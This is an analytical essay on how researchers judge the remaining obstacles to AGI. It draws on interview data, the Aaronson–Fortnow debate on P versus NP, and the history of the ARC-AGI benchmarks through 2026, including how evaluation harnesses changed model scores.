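Todd could not score AAAI's 76%, because the respondents who said "unlikely" gave no date and named no task. The AAAI panel gave more specific reasons for its doubts. According to Brookings, the weaknesses the panel named include long-term planning, generalising beyond the training data, continual learning (acquiring lasting knowledge after training), reasoning about causes and acting in the physical world. Researchers can test these weaknesses one at a time, and not all researchers think they are equally hard problems.

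## How researchers sort the remaining obstacles

A list of weaknesses like the AAAI panel's leaves open how long each one will last. Perhaps researchers sort nearly all obstacles into two groups, those that somebody will overcome soon and those that nobody will ever overcome, and expect very few to take ten or forty years.

If they do, we can infer little about dates from their doubts about current tools. A good idea could change the estimate for overcoming an obstacle from "never" to "next year" without the estimate first falling gradually from, say, 20 years.

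### Problems with a line of attack

People might sort this way because most people estimate how long a job will take by imagining the steps and adding up the time. Researchers can do this for a problem if they can picture a solution made with tools they know, such as collecting some data, training a larger network and running tests for three months. If they can't picture any solution, they have nothing to add up, and answering "a long time" or "never" is a way of admitting that they have no estimate.

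Scientists also learn to avoid such problems. The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble" in the 1960s, and thought that good scientists work on the most important problems they believe they can solve. The mathematician Richard Hamming said in his 1986 talk "You and Your Research" that time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important problems, because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them. He said that physicists at Bell Labs, where he had worked, did not work on these problems, although solving any of them would have made the physicists rich and famous.

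The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied cancer laboratories in the 1980s and found that a problem is "do-able" when scientists can make the tasks in the experiment fit with what their laboratory can provide and with what funders, journals and colleagues will support. A problem can therefore become do-able because somebody pays for it, even if nobody has learned anything new about it.

David Duvenaud, the machine learning researcher who guessed in 2022 that AGI might be 10 to 20 years away, said in his interview with Gates that he chose his research area partly because it offered "satisfying technical developments that are within my reach" and did not need engineering on the scale of DeepMind or OpenAI. He added that he would not focus on it if he were trying his hardest to build AGI. Choosing problems within reach is sensible for a career, but someone who does it for 20 years mostly learns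 to judge problems that take two years and gets almost no practice at judging the ones everybody avoids.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, applied a similar idea to AGI forecasts in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He had noticed that heads of AI laboratories gave three reasons for thinking AGI was decades away. They did not know how to build it with present technology, they knew how much work even their current results took, and they saw every day how stupid their systems were. Yudkowsky replied that future researchers will have different tools, which may make tasks that are now impossible difficult, and tasks that are now difficult easy. All three observations could be true a few years before AGI arrived, so they are weak evidence that AGI is further away than that.

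He gave two historical examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and the brothers flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Wright seems to have meant that he was discouraged and could not see how to achieve flight, although his estimate looks like a forecast for the middle bin.

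Yudkowsky also described a conference panel whose members had confidently said that AGI was decades off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered, more tentatively than before. One said that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that no program would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

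These stories don't show that AGI is near, and Yudkowsky did not think they did. People remember Wright because he was wrong, and forget the many inventors who gave up on something that never worked. Researchers also make mistakes when they do have a method in mind. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His method, searching through symbols according to rules, had already proved theorems, and being able to imagine a solution made it seem closer than it was.

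### What researchers told Gates

If researchers do sort obstacles into two bins, long interviews about AGI should show it. The closest example is *Interview with cvgig* (2022), in which Gates interviewed a computational neuroscientist on 24 March 2022. The neuroscientist thought current approaches were very unlikely to lead to general AI, which they expected to take many large technological steps. Any of those steps could go wrong and limit what the technology could do. Rapid progress did not reassure them, because a curve that will level off can look exponential at first.

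Their deeper objection was that nobody understood what neural networks were doing. They pointed to adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person would see nothing odd, but a network gives a bizarre answer. They complained that most papers at the big conferences showed only that a new method beat its competitors, because that was what companies paid for. This works until the method stops improving, and then researchers need the understanding they didn't take the time to acquire.

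When Gates asked for a date, the neuroscientist said that AGI was "too far in the future" to estimate well, then offered "50 plus years". Gates asked whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand, and the neuroscientist didn't know. They were sure, however, that even basic AI had hundreds of untapped uses, enough to keep the field busy for a very long time. They therefore separated work that people could start now from AGI, for which they had no date. They never called AGI impossible, and they hoped to see some form of it. When Gates suggested that companies might get there just by adding computation, the neuroscientist was sceptical but said that it remained to be seen.

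"Soon or no date" is therefore a better description of this interview than "soon or not at all". Duvenaud fits neither description, since he gave rough dates for several stages on the way to AGI and described his uncertainty as a probability distribution. In *Conversation with Michael Littman*, Littman expected AGI eventually but very far off. None of the three said that researchers in general use two bins. According to *Interviews*, 83 of Gates's 97 interviewees agreed to share anonymised transcripts, and one or two of those transcripts are too few to show how common a habit is.

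The whole group's answers count against the strong version. One breakdown counts each person once, under "wide range" if they ever gave one and otherwise under the soonest date they mentioned. The largest group, 24 people, expected AGI in 50 to 200 years. Another 19 said less than 50 years, nine said more than 200, and 20 gave a wide range. Only 21 said simply that it would not happen, and four gave no usable answer. The middle answer was the most common, but it should have been rare if researchers thought about AGI in two bins.

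Some of those middle answers may be less informative than they appear. The neuroscientist said "50 plus years" a few minutes after Gates had asked them to picture the world "50-plus years into the future", so the number may have come from the question. In comments on Gates (2022), *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates also noted that most of the larger sample had not thought much about a future that distant. Of the thirty people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also gave a date for it. Four of the nine put it more than 200 years away, three 50 to 200 years away, and two within 50 years.

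There is a more important problem with using these answers to test the idea. Gates asked about AGI as a whole, and AGI may depend on several obstacles. Suppose that five fundamental problems remain, that nobody has a line of attack on any of them, and that each has a 2% chance of being solved in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that researchers have solved all five after $t$ years is

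$$P(t)=\left(1-0.98^{\,t}\right)^5.$$

The probability that all five problems are solved reaches one half after about 100 years. Someone who believed this estimate would answer "50 to 200 years" for AGI, even though they could not say when any of the five would be solved. If only one such problem remained, the halfway point would be about 34 years, so the answer depends heavily on how many obstacles a person thinks there are.

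### Three ways of sorting the same field

Three published attempts to count them came to very different results. At one extreme, a sceptic writing on an online forum in 2023 or later lists six problems in basic research that somebody has to solve before AGI is possible:

- hierarchical planning, or breaking a task into smaller tasks that contain smaller ones still, as making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen without stepping on the cat
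- continual learning
- learning from video, which has no natural unit like the word and so no obvious equivalent of predicting the next one
- data efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience
- generalisation to situations unlike those in the training data
- reliability

The sceptic thinks that large language models have made no progress on any of these obstacles. On this view, AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, and beyond that no one can even guess whether it is 30 years away or 120.

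Reliability is a matter of degree, which seems to set it apart from the other obstacles, but small differences in it can decide whether a system is useful. If a system gets each step of a 100-step job right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. These figures assume that the system never corrects its own mistakes, though current systems often do. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, said in 2023 that if language models turned out to be an economic disappointment, which he did not expect, reliability would be the most likely reason.

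The claim of no progress is hard to reconcile with test results, but the sceptic also rejects the tests. In the same essay, they warn against turning a vague idea into a number too early, as if one defined happiness by how often people smile. They prefer to judge progress by reading the research. This objection to tests has some merit, because a score can rise without any gain in the ability people cared about. But nobody else can check the sceptic's judgement, so a reader who sees more progress in the same papers cannot settle the disagreement.

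In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (October 2025), Khoja and Hiscott start from the tests instead. Adam Khoja co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and Dan Hendrycks, its lead author, contributed to the article. Khoja and Hiscott sort advances by size. "Business-as-usual" research and engineering is incremental. A "standard breakthrough" is about as large as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the field, as pretrained transformers did. They then ask which kind of advance is needed for each ability in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost many points.

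| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | What Khoja and Hiscott expect it to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Almost no gap left |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | No gap left |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | No gap left |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 | Business as usual |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Business as usual |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | A standard breakthrough |
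| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Business as usual |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Business as usual |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Business as usual |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Business as usual |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

GPT-5 was 43 points short of AGI on this scale, and Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary work to gain at least 32 of them. Storing long-term memories accounts for another ten, and nothing on the list requires a paradigm shift.

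Some researchers point to a trend of improvement in several abilities. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for spatial layouts, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. These researchers also argue that some apparent failures of reasoning are failures of visual perception. In Raven's matrices, a standard visual intelligence test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description of each problem instead of the picture.

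Hearing is a good example of Fujimura's point. Khoja and Hiscott think the largest AI companies lagged there because they had other priorities. The start-up Sesame AI had built far better voice models, so the know-how evidently existed.

Khoja and Hiscott's case is weakest on understanding how the physical world behaves. IntPhys 2, a test from Meta, measures whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically plausible. The best models did only slightly better than chance. Yann LeCun and others think that solving this may take a more fundamental advance, but Khoja and Hiscott say they would not be surprised if business as usual brought large gains, because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. They may be right, but that general tendency is a different kind of evidence from a score that has already risen by 27 points. They put this obstacle in the "soon" bin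 without a trend or a specific plan, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the two-bin idea.

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to readers of Khoja and Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. The forecast depends on the breakthrough because the other nine abilities are worth only 90 points in total. Even a model with perfect scores on those nine needs more than five of the ten points for storing memories to get above 95. In effect, Khoja was giving at least a 50% chance that somebody would solve most of that problem by the end of 2028. He had no trend to base this on, since both models scored zero for storing memories.

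An earlier essay, written by employees of a small AI company in early 2023, went further. They could think of no obstacle to AGI that would last more than six months once people worked on removing it, and they gave AGI a significant chance of arriving within five years. Their main evidence was that many of the obstacles they had seen five years before were gone.

They were very worried about this and wanted companies to slow down, so they asked readers who saw major obstacles to say so without naming them. That makes the claim almost impossible to examine. One reader doubted that even a third of the researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic would sign it. Another, who had just finished a master's degree in machine learning, did name an obstacle, handling unfamiliar situations, and predicted no AGI for 20 years. As evidence, this reader cited self-driving cars, which had missed their deadlines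 despite billions in investment.

The book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) grades progress by degree, rather than sorting obstacles into bins, on three properties that a bridge from narrow to general AI would need. Scale has been "triumphant" at coverage, or handling a wide variety of tasks. It has brought partial progress on adapting to a new task without human help, since people still have to write the prompts and choose the data. It has contributed almost nothing to a system's ability to change its own structure. For example, a transformer does not turn into a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, when a problem is better suited to one.

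The last grade looks too harsh if software tools count as part of the system, because a language model can write a decision tree, run it and use the answer. But Kriuk's approach avoids a weakness of the other three, because "solved" and "unsolved" are poor labels for an ability that has risen from 0 to 7 out of 10.

### Lasting memory in all three

The three sets of writers differ most clearly on continual learning. All of them were looking at models that stop learning when their training ends. The sceptic counts continual learning among the six fundamental problems and describes the goal as a machine that learns all the time, as people do, with no separate training phase. The sceptic says nobody has made real progress towards this goal, and so gives no date for reaching it.

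Khoja and Hiscott agree that this is the most uncertain gap. Keeping a great deal of text in a model's context can hide the gap, which they call a "capability contortion", but that is impractical over weeks or months, and the model starts afresh with each new session. They think a real solution might involve lasting changes to the model's weights. They still expect a standard breakthrough to be enough, because the problem is "not completely opaque". They quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in August 2025 that there were "lots of ideas that are very close to the ideas we have now". His examples were training a model to learn better from the text in its context and updating its weights while it works.

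These writers agree about what the models of the time could do but disagree about whether anyone has a way to approach the remaining problems, as one would expect from the literature on problem choice. A sceptic may see only a hope in an idea that Amodei considers a promising start. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a position between them. In an interview at Davos published by CMSWire, he said that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". He named it as work to be done, along with better memory and more efficient use of the text a model can process at once.

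The six-month rule gives the most precise prediction, but only once somebody decides when the effort began. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott reported that the leading companies were already putting substantial resources into the problem, which would put the deadline in April 2026. Whether anyone met it depends on whether a model that rereads its own notes has learned anything. If it has not, the 2023 writers could still reply that the serious effort started later, and they could explain almost any delay the same way.

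Even a success would leave room to argue about whether existing tools were enough. Khoja and Hiscott use the first reasoning models as their standard for a breakthrough, and it is debatable whether those models were a new idea. If solving memory takes an advance of the same size, people who think the middle toolbox is enough and people who think it needs one more idea will probably both think they were right.

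### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

In late 2026 Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow, who have both worked on computational complexity for decades, disagreed about how soon anyone will prove that P does not equal NP. Both believe that the two differ, which means roughly that some answers that are quick to check are not quick to find.

In a blog post of 25 November 2026, after AI had produced a run of results in the field, Aaronson wrote that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was not far off. He had doubted an earlier claim. When a researcher announced a proof in 2010, Aaronson promised to add $200,000 of his own money to the official prize if it was correct, and it was not. In his December 2026 post "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown", Fortnow saw no good approach and repeated an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

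Fortnow is relying on the lack of a line of attack, and slow progress on one approach supports him. That approach counts gates, the simple components of a circuit that combine two bits into one. To prove that P and NP differ, it would be enough to show that some problem in NP needs a number of gates that grows faster than every fixed power of the input's length $n$. In 1984 Norbert Blum proved that a certain explicit function needs about $3n$ gates. By 2022 the record had risen only to about $3.1n$, still far short of even $n^2$.

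They also know much about why their methods fail. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that one broad family of arguments cannot settle the question. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed the same for another family, assuming that a strong form of cryptography is secure, and in 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson added a third. So Aaronson knows as well as anyone what a proof has to avoid. But these results rule out only methods, not the theorem, so they don't show how long it will take someone to find a different kind of method.

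Aaronson is relying on the rate at which similar problems have been solved, so the strength of his argument depends on how similar they are. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. Refuting it took a faster algorithm, such as the one in Anthropic's "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", whereas a proof that P and NP differ has to show that no fast algorithm exists. The conjecture that VP differs from VNP is more similar, because it is a version of the P versus NP question for algebraic formulas. Specialists had long seen it as a step toward the original question, and Quanta Magazine reported two proofs of it in December 2026, in "Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture". Those proofs are better evidence for Aaronson than the general pace of progress, though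 the algebraic version was always expected to be easier.

Experts have a mixed record of judging which problems are hard. According to a story told by the mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel, David Hilbert ranked three open problems in a lecture around 1920. He expected to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis himself, thought the youngest people in the audience might live to see Fermat's Last Theorem proved, and said nobody in the room would see a proof that $2^{\sqrt{2}}$ is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The proofs came in the reverse order: the transcendence of $2^{\sqrt{2}}$ in 1930, Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, with AI.

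Fortnow's forecast is easier to test than Aaronson's. A correct proof published during Fortnow's lifetime would refute his forecast, but nobody can confirm it while he is alive. Aaronson's "not far" has no date, so it cannot clearly fail until someone supplies one. If it means within five years, a proof in 2029 would make him right and Fortnow wrong. A proof in 2045 could make both wrong, because the problem would have belonged in the middle bin, which neither of them used.

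Evidence should appear before then. If researchers or their machines prove that some problem in NP needs $10n$ gates, then $n^2$, then more, Aaronson's confidence will look well founded. If AI keeps solving related problems but the proven minimum number of gates barely rises, Fortnow's confidence will look well founded instead. A sudden proof by a method nobody had thought of in 2026 would be harder to interpret, because Fortnow would have been right that there was no good approach but wrong to conclude that he would not live to see a proof.

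## Unfamiliar puzzles and the ARC-AGI tests

The AAAI panel and the online sceptic both said that current systems are weak at generalising to unfamiliar situations. Progress on this obstacle is easier to track than on most, because François Chollet published a test for it in 2019 and almost every important model since then has been scored on it.

### Skill and intelligence

Chollet, then an engineer at Google, explained the idea behind the test in his paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". Researchers had mostly measured progress in AI by skill at particular tasks, such as playing chess or recognising objects in photographs. Chollet objected that developers can produce this skill by building knowledge of the task into the program, or by training it on so many examples that almost every case resembles one of them.

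He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people reach the same standard at a card game that neither had seen before, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand. They are equally skilled, but the first is much better at learning. Without its weighting factors, Chollet's formula is roughly

$$\text{intelligence}=\text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}.$$

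The top of the fraction is larger when the test differs more from what the system has prepared for. The bottom includes what the designers built in and what the system learned from practice. Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would do certain jobs. No general method exists for finding those lengths, so nobody can use the formula to score a real system. As a practical substitute, he made a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1.

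His criticism of language models follows from the same idea. He thinks they store a huge number of patterns from their training text and retrieve the ones that fit, which works as long as a question resembles something in that text. For example, Tom McCoy and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 was much better at decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which is common on the internet, than one that shifts each letter by two, which is no harder. According to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet also attributed apparent progress in the models' weak areas to human annotators making superficial fixes that are brittle and take a lot of labour.

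He favoured combining deep learning with program synthesis, in which software writes a program to fit a set of examples. Neural networks are good at quickly guessing what looks promising, and a computer can check exactly whether a program fits the examples.

### How a puzzle works

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. Here is a small example in the same style, where R, G and B are red, green and blue squares, # is a grey square and a dot is an empty one:

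```
      Example 1               Example 2                Test
  before     after        before     after        before    after
  R . . .   R R R R       . . . .   . . . .       B . . #     ?
  . . . .   . . . .       G . # .   G G # .       . . . .
  B . . .   B B B B       . . . .   . . . .       . . . .
  . . . .   . . . .       R . . .   R R R R       G # . .
```

In the first example, each coloured square on the left edge seems to fill its whole row. The second example contradicts that rule, because green spreads only one square before a grey square blocks it. Nothing blocks the red row, so a better rule is that a colour spreads to the right until it meets grey. In the test grid, blue therefore fills the first three squares of the top row, and the green square at the bottom does not spread. An answer counts only if every square is right.

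Two examples do not prove this rule, since green might always spread by exactly one square. People hardly consider that possibility, because they expect solid objects to block moving ones. Chollet designed the puzzles to need only basic knowledge of this kind, about objects, shapes, counting and goals, and no facts or vocabulary. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep the most important puzzles secret, so memory should be little help. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one.

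### From GPT-3 to o3

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, even though scaling had greatly improved nearly everything else language models did in those years. Other methods did better. In a 2020 contest, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. By late 2024, the best contestants had solved more than half, partly by training a small model further on each puzzle's examples before it answered.

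In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI within the $10,000 computing limit for the public leaderboard, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, as intended, so the format was not new to the model.

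Chollet and his colleagues released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same form, but many require the solver to combine several rules. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that at least two members of the public, with no training, independently solved each puzzle. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* gives scores of 0% for GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, neither of which had training in long reasoning, and 1 to 2% for o3. o3's earlier gains did not carry over to puzzles only moderately harder than the ones it could solve.

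This gap lasted less than two years. In its review of 2025, ARC Prize listed 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 a puzzle. Poetiq's system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it, a method called refinement. GPT-6 Astra reached 95% in September 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with the previous winner's 24.03%. All the winning systems can run offline, so they did not depend on a large company's model reached over the internet.

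Keeping the test puzzles secret did not rule out every kind of preparation. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3, given only grids of digits and no mention of ARC, named the correct ARC colour for each digit in its reasoning. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material, not necessarily including the secret puzzles but including similar ones. Chollet's original complaint was about skill acquired in that way.

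### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. For example, a player might try an action and see a small square move, then steer the square into a bar and see the bar turn. The player might discover only later that lining up the bars finishes the level, and the next level then adds something new.

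The scoring follows Chollet's definition more closely than a count of right answers would. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who completed each level. A system loses points if it needs more actions than that, because each action gives it more experience. People solved all the games, but no one person had to solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a perfect score is well above typical human performance.

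ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported poor first results, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 turned the games into algebra, including equations for reflections, and solved five environments that no model had solved before.

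GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own software. In an adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

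In its notes, Astra recorded the position of each object and what each control did, using its own compressed shorthand, and planned sequences such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". ARC Prize also tried it in a harness where it could run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat, model the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened.

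The efficiency measure counts only actions, so a model can deliberate between moves for as long as its budget allows. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. The score also makes no deduction for knowledge a model got from training, although Chollet's formula does. That omission is defensible, since the games need only basic ideas about objects and space and the human players brought decades of experience too, but it means the ARC-AGI-3 score does not measure intelligence as Chollet defined it.

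### What the adapter changes

Models such as Astra reason privately before each action. OpenAI's engineers found in July that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

The adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the record gets too long, the adapter has the model summarise it (called compaction) instead of deleting the beginning. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. With both turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

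Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. In the standard harness it scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum, while with the adapter it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. A model that has to reconstruct the game each turn benefits from thinking longer each turn, and one that remembers its conclusions has less need to. (The standard results are not perfectly orderly: with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort.)

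The scores do not support the claim in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the software accounts for the whole achievement. Ted Sanders, who co-wrote OpenAI's July post, estimated in kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra* that Sol would have scored roughly 30% on the private games with the adapter. The other figures below come from ARC Prize, some by way of Faisal and ARC Prize's *Results* page.

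| Model, 2026 | Standard harness | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Switching from Sol to Astra added about 55 points in the standard harness and about 70 with the adapter. The adapter added about 22 points to Sol's score and 37 to Astra's. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the adapter, although Astra would not have scored near 100% without it.

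The adapter column gives a more natural comparison with people, who keep their thoughts between moves, and it also matches how customers use the models. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only the notes it chooses to write. No model has done that yet, though Claude Fable 5.2 has come closest, with 81.2%.

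### Whether reasoning models were a new tool

Chollet's supporters can point out that over four years, models grew enormously but their ARC-AGI scores rose by only five percentage points. Then OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and the score rose by 70 points within months. If that training was a new tool, Chollet was right that scaling alone would not produce the ability to adapt. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still maintains that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". ARC Prize agrees, and has ranked the arrival of reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models.

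On the other view, o3 extended old tools, because it was still a transformer and, as noted earlier, both reinforcement learning and written intermediate steps predate it. In its announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment rather than any single invention.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest system that fits this second view. It runs an openly available language model on limited hardware. For the grid puzzles, several agents each write and test programs that might transform the grids, and another agent revises their answers. For the games, an agent makes a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ones it has ruled out. The model's weights stay fixed during a game. Frieder's best entries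 scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Some of his entries used further reinforcement learning, but he attributes the results to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any one component.

Model size also seems to matter. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3 in October 2026, when the best models scored above 96%. That suggests long reasoning works well only on top of a strong pretrained model, though the companies may also train their small models differently. The evidence from the grid puzzles is less clear. A network with 76 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading language models, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard after its developers trained it from scratch.

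Both sides accept these facts, and the dates are more useful than a debate about whether o3 counts as "new". Reasoning models were already in use when ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and they were the normal kind of leading model when ARC-AGI-3 came out a year later. The current tools therefore already included reasoning models when people concluded from the near-zero scores on those two tests that current tools were not enough. Models have since scored above 95% on both, and no company has announced a new basic idea that explains the improvement. These results don't refute Chollet's claim about the narrow toolbox, but they do refute a similar claim about the middle toolbox for puzzles and games of this kind.

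Commenters in kibae's thread cite an article in The Information reporting that Astra does part of its reasoning in hidden states instead of written text, by running the same layers of the network repeatedly. If so, Astra's jump may be partly due to a technique that earlier reasoning models lacked, though one commenter pointed out that such networks are not a new concept. Google's and Anthropic's models passed 97% within ten weeks of Astra. The technique would look less essential if they did so without it, but the companies disclose too little to tell.

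In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) finds it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI model builds symbolic models of its surroundings, since he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs them. Chollet could claim similar vindication for program synthesis, because Frieder's agents write programs and check them against examples, much as he recommended. Both have a good case about the kind of computation these tasks require, but a weaker one if they meant that engineers would have to build the symbolic part separately. This is because a neural network writes the text that makes up Astra's shorthand, and a language model writes the programs in Frieder's system.

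### What a perfect score leaves open

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when it published Astra's results. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. Few real-world situations are like this. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said that the evidence for calling Astra AGI was still lacking, although executives at OpenAI and NVIDIA had just announced that AGI was here. Marcus agrees, and thinks the key question is how robust Astra's world models are outside such games.

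An ARC-AGI test can provide good evidence that a system falls short of AGI, even though it can't establish that a system has reached it. A system that fails at something untrained people find easy lacks an ability that AGI must have. Passing shows only that the system has that ability or that its developers prepared it well for the test, though the name "ARC-AGI" encourages people to expect more from a pass than the test's designers promised. ARC Prize has replaced its test each time models caught up, so critics may suspect it of moving the goalposts, but each new test can still reveal a missing ability.

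Companies may have trained their models specifically for ARC-AGI-3. In February 2026, before the test's launch, Chollet wrote that scores would "go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted it "like they did for ARC-2", according to a quotation in a thread under a comment by intenex. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but a company can build thousands of similar games and train on those. No company has said how much of this it did. Such practice could teach a model a general habit of exploring and testing guesses, which would be valuable, or only the conventions of these particular games, which would be the kind of preparation Chollet objected to in 2019. The model's results on a new kind of test would show which it had learned.

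Chollet had expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it, but they took about six months. A commenter in kibae's thread quotes him as saying, after Astra's release, that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated and would surprise many people whose views came from older models. He also reviewed the article in which ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. Whereas ARC-AGI-1 tasks required only finding a simple rule about coloured squares, Faisal says ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and aim it at the "invention gap", with tasks that need genuinely new ideas.

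## Unsolved problems in mathematics

Mathematics has many unsolved problems that need new ideas. A model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody had found, and if specialists have failed at a problem for decades, the usual methods probably don't work on it. In 2026 AI solved several of the most famous of these problems.

### From contests to research

In 2024 the strongest mathematical AI was a specialist system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. It solved three difficult problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took days. General language models were much weaker, so it was reasonable to expect that mathematical research would need a new kind of AI, or at least a purpose-built one.

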